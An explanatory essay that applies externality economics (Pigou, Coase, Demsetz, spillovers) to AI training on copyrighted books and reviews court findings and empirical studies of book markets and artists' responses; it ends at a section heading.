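# Is AI training on books a negative externality, and how has the law priced such costs?

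## What happens to a book in AI training, and what is an externality?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Developers make them by running huge quantities of existing writing through a computer program, a process called training, and they value books more than most other writing. Many of those books are still in copyright, which gives the author, or a publisher who has acquired the right, exclusive control over copying. Developers have often copied them without asking or paying. In *Training on Trial*, Bruni counted nearly one hundred active US lawsuits over generative AI in spring 2026, most of them about training without permission.

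The authors in those suits describe a loss that AI firms cause and do not pay for. Economists call such a cost a negative externality and have some familiar remedies for it. Whether the term fits is disputed and depends on what a developer does with a book.

### One book, from the page to the model

Kirk Wallace Johnson wrote *The Feather Thief*, a non-fiction book about a natural history heist. In 2024, he and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company did with books like his.

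Anthropic first got books from pirate libraries, online collections of books copied without permission. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. The company downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror a year later. These pirated files included four copies of Johnson's *The Feather Thief*. In 2024 the company switched to buying print books. It bought millions, often second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. *The Feather Thief* was among these books too. Anthropic barely tried to license books from publishers. The man in charge of getting books sent an email or two to major publishers and let the conversations lapse, although another large technology company soon reached such a deal.

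All these files went into a central library that Anthropic planned to keep forever. Engineers then chose subsets for training. They made a working copy of each chosen book, and from it a cleaned copy without page numbers and running headers. Software then turned the cleaned copy into tokens, because a language model can only take numbers as input. Each token is a number that stands for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At least one of Johnson's books went through all of these stages.

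The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates training with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Given the tokens for "There are few", it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "people" gets 2 per cent. The training program compares that output with the word Austen wrote and adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes slightly more probable. It then repeats the process for "in", "England" and the rest of the text. Another book in the training data, by Lemony Snicket, has a sentence that begins "There are few sights", which shifts the same weights in a different direction. After trillions of these small adjustments, the weights mostly reflect regularities that many texts share, such as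 grammar, facts and genre conventions, and very little of any one page.

Mostly, but not always. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Even if a model gives each token a 90 per cent probability, its chance of producing a 50-token passage exactly is about 0.5 per cent, so a high probability for a long passage is a strong sign that the weights encode that text, which researchers call memorization. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and computed the chance that it would continue with the next 50 exactly, sliding this window along the entire text. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B,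 a Meta model, had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the first few words of the Harry Potter novel were enough to regenerate nearly the whole book.

Books get this treatment because they are edited, long, well organised and varied. In one dataset that Google researchers used in 2022, 4 million books made up about a fifth of the text, even though the dataset held more than 2 billion documents. Still, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and electricity. That extra spending gives a rough idea of what the books were worth to the company.

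In the last step, output, a customer types a request and the finished model writes a reply, usually with filters that block some requests and answers. Johnson and the other authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone a copy of their books. But Claude could help people write books that compete with theirs.

### Three acts that can do harm

This process can be divided into acquiring a copy of the book, training on it, and selling output that competes with it. Each step can cost the author money, and the amounts are largely unrelated.

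When a firm acquires a book from a pirate library, the author may lose a sale. For any one firm and title, the loss is small, roughly what the author earns on a single copy. Buying the book second-hand is lawful but also earns the author nothing, since royalties come from the sale of new copies.

A developer can use one file of a book for any number of training runs, and readers can still buy the book. At this stage, the author may lose a fee for permission to train, if the law requires permission and the developer would have paid for it. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume by ten economists, describes two extremes. If training is a purely additional use of a work, the author's existing income is unchanged. If it wholly replaces uses that people would have paid for, it only transfers wealth away from authors. The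 volume places the likely effect somewhere between the two.

Selling output can cause a far larger loss, because the loss grows with the amount of output rather than the number of copies the developer made. A chatbot that recites a novel works much like piracy, but output can also substitute for a work without resembling it. Lutes gives the example of a recording artist who used to commission songs and now generates them cheaply. The songwriter loses the commissions even if no generated song sounds like theirs.

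People often confuse these harms, especially when they cite evidence of memorization. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a property of the model's weights, from extraction, which is the reproduction of memorized text in its output. It separates both from market substitution, which depends on whether someone would take the copy instead of buying the original. Evidence of memorization or extraction does not establish market substitution, and a model that has memorized nothing could still flood a genre with rival books.

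In practice, a firm can also do one of these acts without the others. Anthropic kept pirated books that it had decided not to train on. A firm that pays full price for every book can still sell output that competes with them, so a penalty for piracy puts no price on that competition. US judges have already ruled on acquisition and training separately.

### What an externality is

A negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction and that its price leaves out. The usual formula is:

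social cost = private cost + external cost

The private cost of production is what the producer pays, and the external cost is what falls on outsiders. Economists distinguish external costs from pecuniary externalities, which are losses that reach others only through changed prices or lost business. They use "spillover" for a benefit that others enjoy without paying.

Pollution is the textbook case of a negative externality. Suppose a dye works can make three batches of dye, each costing it $60 in labour and materials. Customers will pay $120 for the first batch, $100 for the second and $80 for the third. The waste from each batch also kills $30 worth of fish that belong to a fishery downstream, so the social cost of a batch is $60 + $30 = $90. If the works doesn't have to pay for the fish, it makes all three batches, because even the third sells for $20 more than it costs the works to make.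 But the third batch is worth only $80 to its buyer, so making it leaves people $10 worse off overall. The first two are still worth making, because each is worth more than $90 to its buyer.

Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, proposed the classic remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which is to charge the producer an amount equal to the external cost. With a charge of $30 a batch, the works faces the full cost of $90 and drops the third batch. A Pigouvian charge is not meant to eliminate all pollution, and it does not by itself compensate anyone, since the money goes to the treasury unless a law sends it to the fishery. The authorities also need to know the external cost. If they guessed $50, the works would face a cost of $110 and would also drop the second batch, even though it was worth making.

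In a 1960 article, Ronald Coase described another approach, which is to settle who holds the right and let the two sides bargain. If the fishery has a right to clean water, the works can buy permission to pollute for $30 or more a batch. The works will pay that for the first two batches, which earn it $60 and $40, but not for the third, which earns $20. If the works has a right to pollute, the fishery will offer up to $30 to stop a batch, which is enough only for the third. Either way, the works makes two batches. Who holds the right determines who pays whom, and no official has to estimate the damage.

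This assumes that bargaining is cheap. Suppose each deal costs $15 in lawyers and meetings. If the works has the right to pollute, a deal to stop the third batch would gain the parties only $10 between them, so they make no deal and the works produces all three batches. If the other party has a right to clean water, a deal to allow the second batch would also gain them only $10, so the works produces just one. The costs of finding the other party, negotiating, paying and policing the deal are called transaction costs. When they are large, who holds the right at first affects what gets produced as well as who gets paid.

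The costs of reaching a deal may be very large for books. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, observe that collecting material for training is fairly easy, but reaching an agreement with the creator of every work could cost so much that it rules training out. If a novel is worth $20 to a developer and its author would accept $5, but clearing the rights costs $50, no deal happens even though both would like one. Lutes adds, however, that if a work is worth less to the developer than the author would accept, it is efficient for no deal to happen, unless someone else bears a cost or gains a benefit.

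Giving the right to the public shifts the burden of searching to the author. Lutes considers a singer whose voice others want to imitate, and argues that many users can find one singer more easily than one singer can find every user. Authors face the same problem, because they often cannot tell which firms have copied their books. But an AI developer has a harder search than someone imitating a singer, since training calls for rights in millions of works rather than one voice.

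### Why a book is unlike a river

When the dye works kills fish, nobody else can eat them, but a book's text is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Only one person can comfortably read a paperback at a time, but any number of readers and training runs can use its words without wearing them out. If training harms authors or readers, it must do so in some way other than using up the text, such as through lost income or books that never get written.

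Non-rivalry is also why copyright exists and why it has limits. Suppose a novel takes $50,000 worth of an author's time, while each extra digital copy costs almost nothing. Five thousand readers would pay $12 for it and another five thousand would pay $4. If anyone may sell copies, competition drives the price towards zero. All ten thousand can read the book, but the author earns nothing and, foreseeing this, may not write it. With copyright, the author can charge $12 and earn $60,000, which covers the cost. The second group then goes without a book they value at $20,000 in total, although supplying them would cost almost nothing. A price of $4 would reach everybody but raise only $40,000, less than the novel cost to write.

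Economists call this the trade-off between incentives and access. de Rassenfosse and colleagues stress that protecting the revenue of existing books is not the goal in itself; making those books free would do more good today, but some future books would go unwritten because authors would no longer have a reason to write them. High prices can also hold back new writing, because authors learn from and build on existing books. Some people would write without pay, which weakens the case for strong protection, though publishers still have to recover what they spend on editing and marketing. The right amount of protection therefore depends on how much a work costs to make and how easily others can copy it, and new technology keeps changing both. Generative AI makes some kinds of writing cheaper, which is a reason for less protection, but it may also divert income from the authors whose work it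 draws on, which is a reason for more.

Legislators have addressed the trade-off by giving authors a broad right with exceptions. In the United States, the fair use exception allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market.

The European Union's text and data mining exception, part of a 2019 copyright directive, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis without a licence. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, but the opt-out does not apply to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research.

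## Does training on books meet the definition of a negative externality?

Copyright lets authors collect part of the value of their books and leaves the rest to readers, later writers and anyone else who can use it. A developer that trains on a novel without paying may be using some of that remaining value, or it may be taking something from the author. Remedies designed for pollution make sense for training only in the second case.

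People who say AI creates negative externalities often mean something other than training. *Taxing the Slop*, a newsletter article, treats "the sheer volume of outputs as the externality" and suggests a levy that rises with volume. One of its examples is Deezer, a French music streaming service that receives about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up 44 per cent of its uploads but less than 3 per cent of its streams. The complaint about volume would apply even if developers had paid for every song they trained on.

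Other economists apply the term to the sale of data. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) starts from research on privacy, in which a person who sells her own data also reveals information about others, and the price leaves out the cost to them. Creative works overlap in a similar way, so a writer who licenses her novel also sells some of what other writers had to offer. On this view, training can have external costs even when the developer pays for the work.

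### The case that authors confer a benefit

The idea that property rights exist to deal with externalities owes much to the economist Harold Demsetz. The main example in Demsetz's *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) is hunting among the Indigenous peoples of the Labrador Peninsula. At first anyone could hunt anywhere, so each successful hunt left less game for the next hunter, and nobody had a reason to conserve the stock. This effect was small while people hunted mainly for food. Then the fur trade made pelts valuable, hunting increased, and families began to divide the forest into private territories. No such rights developed on the south-western plains, where the animals had less commercial value and wandered too far to fence in cheaply.

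Demsetz concluded that property rights emerge when the gain from making people bear the effects of their actions exceeds the cost of doing so. In a few sentences at the end, he called the problems of copyright "closely analogous" to those of land. An author today could use his reasoning to argue that a new right should follow because language models have made old novels valuable as training material, much as the fur trade made beavers valuable in his example.

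Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thinks Demsetz was wrong about copyright because text is non-rival, whereas hunters can run out of beavers. In *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding* (2004), he therefore argues that nearly all the externalities in intellectual property are positive, and that economics treats positive and negative externalities differently. A factory that escapes part of its costs will produce too much, so it should face all of them. But a producer doesn't need to capture every benefit to produce. People plant flowers in their front gardens even though they cannot charge passers-by for the view. A reader who would pay $100 for *Hamlet* gets it for far less, and publishers still print it. Lemley thinks it is enough that creators can cover their costs and make a reasonable profit.

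He and another law professor, Brett Frischmann, extended this argument in *Spillovers* (2006), citing abundant evidence that innovations are worth far more to society than to the innovators, and good evidence that these spillovers encourage more innovation. Frischmann's *Spillovers Theory and Its Conceptual Boundaries* (2009) gives two reasons for leaving many externalities alone. Some are "irrelevant", meaning that compensation would not change anyone's behavior. Charging for a use can also suppress the benefits that follow from it. Suppose a historian's work with an archive is worth $100 to the public, but she can earn only $10 from it. If the archive charges $15, she won't do the work, and the public loses the $100 benefit.

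Demsetz replied that this does not prove inefficiency unless someone can name an institution that measures demand better or more cheaply than the market. Frischmann answered that courts can probably identify at least some activities where the market persistently undervalues a use, and that fair use arguably lets them do so.

Applied to AI, the argument is that training is one more spillover, with much of the benefit going to people who use the models. Training does not use up the text, but AI-written fiction may compete with novels for readers' limited time and money. Lemley wrote about uses that do not harm creators, but he accepts that the law should step in if a use takes so much income that creators cannot cover their fixed costs. The spillovers argument therefore doesn't rule out a harm from AI, though authors must show that the harm is large enough to change what they write.

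### Lost sales and ordinary competition

Even if AI output takes readers from authors, many economists would hesitate to compare that loss with pollution, because every successful product takes customers from older ones. Demsetz did count such losses as externalities, but he observed that a society may let people harm a competitor by making a better product while forbidding them to shoot him.

A loss of this sort is a pecuniary externality. If new competition lowers the price of a novel from $12 to $10, the author loses $2 on each copy and the buyer gains $2. By contrast, the fish that the dye works poisoned were lost to everyone.

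Zorina Khan, an economist who studies the history of intellectual property, disputes the authors' claims. In *Grand Theft AI?* (2025), she argues that AI firms use books as an input and profit in a separate market, for prediction, instead of taking revenue from authors in the market for content. A chatbot that mentions a book may even help to sell it. She says the lawsuits rest on the mistaken assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss. That is a fair warning, but separate markets can share customers. A publisher of travel guides loses business when travellers ask a chatbot where to stay instead of buying a guide.

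The claim that gains and losses cancel out also assumes that firms compete, prices reflect costs, and price changes are small (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986, *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*). In such a market, the last unit sells for about what it cost to make, so a firm that loses the sale loses almost nothing. An e-book, by contrast, may sell for $12 and cost almost nothing to supply, so a lost sale takes nearly $12 away from the money that has to cover the writing and editing.

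Greenwald and Stiglitz show that price effects also stop cancelling out when people lack information. Suppose readers value a good novel at $12 and a bad one at $2, but cannot tell which is which before they buy. If half the novels on sale are good, a reader will pay up to $7 for one. If poor AI-written novels reduce the share of good ones to a quarter, she will pay at most $4.50. Writers of good novels lose income even though readers value good novels as much as before.

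The same is true when markets are incomplete, meaning that some trades people would like to make have no market. A reader who would pay $30 for a $12 novel has no easy way to put the other $18 towards the author's next one. Few people can order a book that nobody has thought of yet. A novelist three years into a project can't readily insure herself against losing readers to a newly released model. Lee and Zeckhauser's *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (1982) examines missing markets of this insurance-like kind.

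This weakens the reply that lost sales are "only" pecuniary, but it doesn't establish the authors' case. Greenwald and Stiglitz say that information is imperfect and markets are incomplete in practically all economies, so their result applies to television and video games as much as to AI. They prove that some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off, but choosing the right one and setting its size requires facts about the particular market.

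### When lost sales stop a book

Suppose a hypothetical novel would cost its author $20,000, mostly in time, and earn her $24,000, a gain of $4,000. Readers would get $10,000 of value beyond what they pay, so the novel would make society $14,000 better off.

Suppose AI output takes $3,000 of the novel's sales. The author still clears $1,000, so she writes the book. Her lost $3,000 goes to the AI firm or stays with readers who found something cheaper. The loss is mostly a transfer, though there may be some waste, since generating text uses electricity while another digital copy of the novel costs almost nothing. In Frischmann's sense, the externality is irrelevant because it doesn't change what the author does.

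Now suppose AI output takes $6,000. The novel would earn $18,000, which is $2,000 less than it costs, and an author who expects this will not write it. The loss to society is:

loss = $4,000 + $10,000 − V = $14,000 − V

Here V is the value that the AI substitutes add, minus the cost of supplying them. Without the novel, society is $9,000 worse off if V is $5,000 and $2,000 better off if V is $16,000.

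When there is a loss, much of it falls on people who had no part in the switch to AI. A reader who chooses AI output over the novel considers only what each is worth to her, not the readers who still wanted the novel and would together have spent $18,000 on it. Later developers also lose, because they cannot train on a book that does not exist. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a model by Yang and Zhang in which generous fair use can help society when training data is abundant but backfires when new human work is scarce.

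Frischmann and Lemley recognised this possibility well before chatbots. Frischmann notes that what at first looks like a mere transfer of wealth may turn out over time to be a real external effect. The novel, for example, survives a $3,000 loss of sales but not a $6,000 loss.

Joseph Stiglitz makes a similar argument about news. He told Fortune (2026) that AI is recreating a paradox he and Sanford Grossman described in 1980: if market prices reveal all the available information, nobody has a reason to pay for collecting it. In *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (2025), Stiglitz and Maxim Ventura-Bolet model news producers who earn money from visits, a business that AI endangers. They find that the amount of truthful information may fall without adequate regulation, in which they include intellectual property protection. In a later newspaper article, *AI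 and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (2026), they count expert-written books among the sources that the old incentives sustained. The comparison suits manuals better than novels, because a summary can replace much of what a reader wanted from a news story or a manual but less of a novel.

In this example, damages based on the author's own losses would not match the loss to society. If lost sales are $3,000, the author loses that amount but society loses little, so the damages would be too high. If lost sales are $6,000, the author gives up a profit of only $4,000 while society loses up to $14,000, so the damages could be far too low.

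Whether lost sales are a social loss also depends on timing. If the author finishes the novel before the AI competitor appears, losing $6,000 leaves her $2,000 out of pocket, but readers still have the book. Every book that a model has trained on was likewise already written, so its lost sales, though they can be painful and arguably unfair, are mostly transfers. The social loss comes later, when she or other authors look at their likely earnings and decide not to start another book.

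Not every author will make that decision. One who expects to earn $60,000 from a book that costs her $20,000 to write would still profit if she lost $6,000, and some people would write for no pay. The size of the social loss depends on how many authors expect to earn only slightly more than their costs, and that number has to be measured.

A television series that reduced the novel's earnings by $6,000 would stop the novel just as surely, but hardly anyone would want to charge the studio. Authors who want to charge AI firms need a reason beyond the lost earnings, and the obvious one is that the firms used books to build their product.

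### How much of the competition depends on training on books

The strength of that reason depends on how much training on books contributes to the competing output. In the example, the novel can lose up to $4,000 in sales before the author gives up. If a model trained on everything except copyrighted books would still take $5,000 of those sales, she would give up whether or not the model was trained on them. If that model would take only $3,000, training on the books would be what made her give up.

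No one seems to have directly measured which case is more realistic, and some economists assume an answer in their models. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, study a platform that trains an AI on its creators' work and then sells the AI's output alongside theirs, as some stock photography sites do. They assume that the AI would earn nothing without this training, because customers could use a general-purpose system elsewhere. That assumption may be reasonable for a photography site, but it is much less obviously so for a general chatbot that has also trained on a large part of the web.

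The court found that Anthropic could have trained its models without books, at greater expense. A model trained that way might have arrived later, cost more or written duller prose, and any of these would have let authors keep more of their readers for a while. But it would still have competed with them. The harm from training on books is therefore only the extra harm that a model trained on books does to authors compared with one trained without them, which may be much smaller than the total harm from AI output.

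The answer also depends on how many books are in question. A single novel is one of millions, and if its author had withdrawn it, the model would have been practically the same and competed just as much with her work. Withdrawing every copyrighted novel might have changed the model a good deal. Pollution often works like this, since one car's exhaust makes no noticeable difference to a city's air. With books, though, the people who lose sales may not be the ones who supplied the training material. A first-time thriller writer whose book came out after training ended can lose readers to a model trained on other people's thrillers. A fee for each book in the training data would pay those other writers but not her.

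### Harm in both directions

The discussion so far has treated the harm as something AI firms do to authors. Ronald Coase thought it was a mistake to frame such disputes this way. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he wrote, "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) reprints the full passage, in which he concludes that the aim is "to avoid the more serious harm".

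Between the dye works and the fishery, whichever lacked the right to the river bore a cost. The same reasoning applies to training on a novel. If the author holds the right to control training, a developer that trains without asking imposes a cost on her. If the public holds that right, she has provided a benefit, and a new rule requiring the developer to pay would impose a cost on the developer. The copying and its consequences are the same in both cases, so whether training is an imposed cost or an unpaid benefit depends on who holds the right.

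A lost training fee cannot by itself show that training causes a negative externality. The fee counts as the author's loss only if she had the right to charge it, which is the point in dispute. Lawyers on both sides can make this circular argument, since a developer that calls its use a free benefit has assumed that the author had no right to refuse.

If lost sales prevent a novel from being written, however, society loses $14,000 − V no matter who holds the right. Coase's approach also explains why V should be included. In his best-known example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a farmer's land. One strip yields $12 of crops and costs $10 to farm, but the cattle destroy $3 of the crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, both gain if he pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the strip unplanted. Similarly, if AI can supply some kinds of writing so cheaply that readers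 gain more than they lose, it may be better for authors to write something else.

Protecting authors also has external costs. *Intellectual property, complex externalities, and the knowledge commons*, an article in *Public Choice*, argues that strict rights make it more expensive to build on existing ideas, so people leave valuable material unused. When a licensing deal fails, people who would have used a cheaper or better model are third parties to that deal, just as a novel's readers are third parties to a chatbot subscription.

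### A verdict on each act

When an AI firm downloads a book from a pirate library, the author may lose one sale. That loss is too small to determine whether she writes another book, although the total across millions of files is considerable. The firm saves what the author loses, so the loss is closer to an unpaid bill than to pollution, and copyright already gives the author a claim. Buying a second-hand copy is an ordinary purchase, so it isn't a negative externality.

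Training alone is mostly a spillover, since it takes no reader away and the missing fee is a cost to the author only if she had the right to charge it. The fee can still matter. Suppose an author's next book will cost $20,000 to write and earn $19,000 from readers. A $2,000 training fee would get it written, and without one readers lose the book. This is the standard problem of an unpaid benefit, and the remedy is to get enough money to authors like her. Discouraging developers from training would not help her, unlike discouraging a dye works from polluting, which helps the fishery.

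Selling output that competes with books is a negative externality in the full sense only under three conditions. It must take enough income from authors to prevent new books from being written, those books must be worth more than what replaces them, and the loss must exceed what the same firms would have caused without training on books. Otherwise, authors bear a pecuniary loss, like any producer with a new rival. Output that recites a book is an easier case because it obviously depends on that book and the reader may not need to buy the book. A charge on each book copied would match these losses poorly because it would fall equally on a model that only writes software and on one that fills a genre with cheap novels, although only the novels compete for an author's readers.

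## What harm to authors and to shared knowledge has been measured?

Lost sales become a loss to society when they stop authors from writing books that readers would have valued. Nobody seems to have counted these unwritten books, which would be hard to do. Researchers have instead measured how many books reach the market, what they earn, and whether artists post less work once AI arrives. Most of these studies cover AI output that competes with human work, and only a few come close to isolating the effect of training.

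### More books, less money per book

Amazon has over two-thirds of the world's e-book market, and anyone can publish there without a publisher. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of English-language e-books released there each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, when it passed 300,000. Releases in travel, the fastest-growing category, rose about ninefold. Some of the growth may have causes other than AI, because releases were already climbing before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

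Reimers and Waldfogel also ran previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. It flagged almost nothing published before 2023. The flagged share then rose to 30 per cent during 2023, 45 per cent during 2024 and more than 60 per cent during 2025.

Most of these AI books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of ratings a book received as a stand-in for sales, and found that AI books drew about 61 per cent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Much of that gap arose because authors whose earlier books had few readers were more likely to adopt AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, a little over a third of the gap remained.

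The number of human-written books and their readership stayed roughly stable. Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released in eight narrow categories from 2008 to 2025. Authors who had started before the AI boom released more books from 2024 onwards than authors usually do at the same stage of their careers. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced these authors.

That is the best evidence against the authors' case, but it measures the number of books, not income. An established author might publish more because AI helps her write faster, or because each book now earns less and she needs to sell more of them. About a tenth of the recent books by established authors contained AI-generated text.

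In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the revenue of 14,419 e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, nearly all of them self-published genre fiction such as romance and thrillers. A large publisher supplied daily Amazon sales figures. The researchers used Pangram to check the full text of each book, and classed AI text as "substantial" if it made up more than a quarter of the book. Books with substantial AI text accounted for 20 per cent of the titles but only 11 per cent of the revenue in the months around launch. However, their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in spring 2026.

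Over the period, the number of titles selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. This comparison probably exaggerates the financial pressure on authors because the sample contains no books from before 2023. The stock of titles therefore starts near zero and can only grow, and older books tend to sell less than new ones.

A fairer test compares books' combined earnings from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average revenue per selling title fell in seven of eight genres, even for books with no detected AI text. It rose 35 per cent in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre that AI text reached last and where it was least common.

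The theory of market dilution predicts this pattern. It holds that AI output can harm a work's market by flooding it with competing works that copy none of its text. But the pattern does not prove the theory. Genres differ in many ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. Revenue per title rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and fell only afterwards. An influx of inexperienced human authors could also have lowered the average.

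Detection is another weak point. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews, notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. If Pangram missed some AI text, some of the lower-earning books it classified as human-written were also AI books.

The two studies are compatible. Suppose an author used to publish two books a year that earned $5,000 each and now publishes three that earn $3,000 each. She writes 50% more books, but her annual income has fallen from $10,000 to $9,000.

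Both studies measure the effect of competing output, but neither compares it with the output of a model that had never trained on books, so they cannot show how much of the competition depends on that training. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer one hint from their search for rare phrases, which appear in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45 per cent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI titles, 38 per cent in the top human ones, and 19 per cent in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards. AI titles that earned more also tended to contain more of these phrases, so borrowing from books may help AI fiction to sell. However, the measure cannot show that a model copied any particular book, and human best-sellers also reuse a good deal of language.

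No comparable study seems to have measured revenue for books from established publishers, such as Johnson's *The Feather Thief*. It also seems that no study has tracked authors' total incomes before and after 2022 against a comparison group.

### What authors report

Surveys fill part of that gap, but not very well. In October 2026 the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations (IFRRO), which represents collecting societies, published a survey of nearly 2,000 people. More than 90 per cent agreed that generative AI had directly harmed rights holders' earnings (Albanese, 2026, *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*). More than half thought licences for AI use would greatly improve their own finances.

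The reported results don't include an estimate of the loss, and the survey had no comparison group. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and people who feel harmed are more likely to answer requests such as Copyright Agency's *Call for responses to short survey on market impact of generative AI* (2026), an Australian collecting society's appeal to its members. IFRRO's members also have a financial interest, since they would sell the licences. The survey is good evidence that rights holders are worried, but we can infer little from it about how much they have lost.

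Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them exclusively self-published, in which 45 per cent used AI in their work and 48 per cent neither used it nor planned to. For some authors, then, AI's help with writing offsets part of the extra competition.

The evidence about freelance work is firmer. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a review for the European Parliament, cites several studies of freelance platforms, where demand and earnings have fallen for writing, translation and graphic design. The cause is competition from AI output. An author who supports her novel-writing with translation work could lose that income even if her books sell as well as before.

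### What a model gains from a particular book

If training on books makes a model much better, authors have a stronger claim to have contributed to the product that competes with them. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, looked for this effect in commercial models. They removed a character's name from a short passage and asked each model to fill it in. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, someone pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the right answer is "Grover".

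Jia and Nagaraj's sample had 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic and others downloaded. Comparing the two groups directly could mislead, because the books in Books3 might also be the ones people discuss most online. The researchers therefore used the year of publication, which affected a book's chance of being included because the pirate library that supplied Books3 had collected far more books from some years than from others. The method works if the year has no other effect on how well a model can guess the names.

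They found that inclusion raised accuracy by 21 to 23 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models. It had no detectable effect on the smaller Llama model. These are relative gains, so a 22 per cent gain would take a model from 20 correct names in 100 to about 24. The effect was larger for less popular books, presumably because summaries and quotations of popular books appear all over the web.

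In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Sag objects to calling this "performance" and argues that the test measures memorization, which has little to do with whether a model can summarise, translate or follow instructions. Jia and Nagaraj themselves call it a relatively narrow test and say that it shows nothing about sales. Sag is right that we can't infer from the result how much worse a chatbot would be without books.

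The evidence suggests that training on a book makes a model more accurate about that book, which threatens sales of manuals and local histories more than sales of novels.

Models that recite whole books could do more damage, but pirating a novel this way looks expensive so far. Peukert estimates that reconstructing the first Harry Potter book from a model costs about $30, takes at least 17 minutes and requires considerable technical skill, while a used copy costs less than $2.

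Some digital uses help authors. Peukert cites a study by Nagaraj and Reimers, which found that digitisation by Google Books could increase print sales, especially of less popular titles. This gives some support to Khan's suggestion that a chatbot could help sell the books it mentions. But Google Books directs searchers to a particular book, while a chatbot's answer may leave them with no need to open one.

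### Artists who withheld their work

The best evidence on how creators react to training itself comes from photography. In 2020 Unsplash, a free stock-photo site, released 25,000 of its images for training commercial AI. Peukert and four colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with others on the site. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, but afterwards those in the dataset uploaded fewer pictures and were more likely to leave.

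Accounts of the study differ on the size of the drop. Peukert's review for the European Parliament gives roughly 20 per cent, while *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, gives around 40 per cent. According to the Esade article, the release also reduced the variety of new images by about 4 per cent over three years.

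Competition can hardly explain the initial drop, because the public had no good image generators in 2020. The gap between the two groups widened after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out. Stable Diffusion competed with both groups, so the gap probably widened because photographers realised what the dataset was for. They were also three times as likely to join a paid Unsplash service that keeps pictures out of AI training, which suggests some would have kept contributing on better terms.

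Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied a similar event at DeviantArt, a large online art platform. On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt launched the image generator DreamUp and included members' art in the training data by default. It reversed the default two days later, after protests. Lin followed 6,835 artists and compared digital artists with makers of jewellery, dolls and woodwork, whose work is less exposed to an image generator. Among those who did not use AI, the digital artists posted 21 per cent fewer works a month than the craft artists after the launch.

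This event combined training with a new competitor, so it cannot fully separate their effects. However, Lin found no sign that AI images were drawing viewers away from human artists, and most complaints were about training. Among 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram, Lin found that the digital artists did not cut back there. They seem to have kept making art and only stopped showing some of it on DeviantArt. Viewers and anyone collecting training data from the site lost access to those works.

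Similar evidence comes from China. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, found that artists became less active on one platform, Lofter, after it launched an image generator, and more active on another, at least in the short term, after it banned AI art. An earlier study of Lofter, which Lin cites, put the fall in activity at 40 to 50 per cent. The fall persisted after Lofter removed the generator, so it looks more like a loss of trust than a response to competition.

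### Artists who faced new competition

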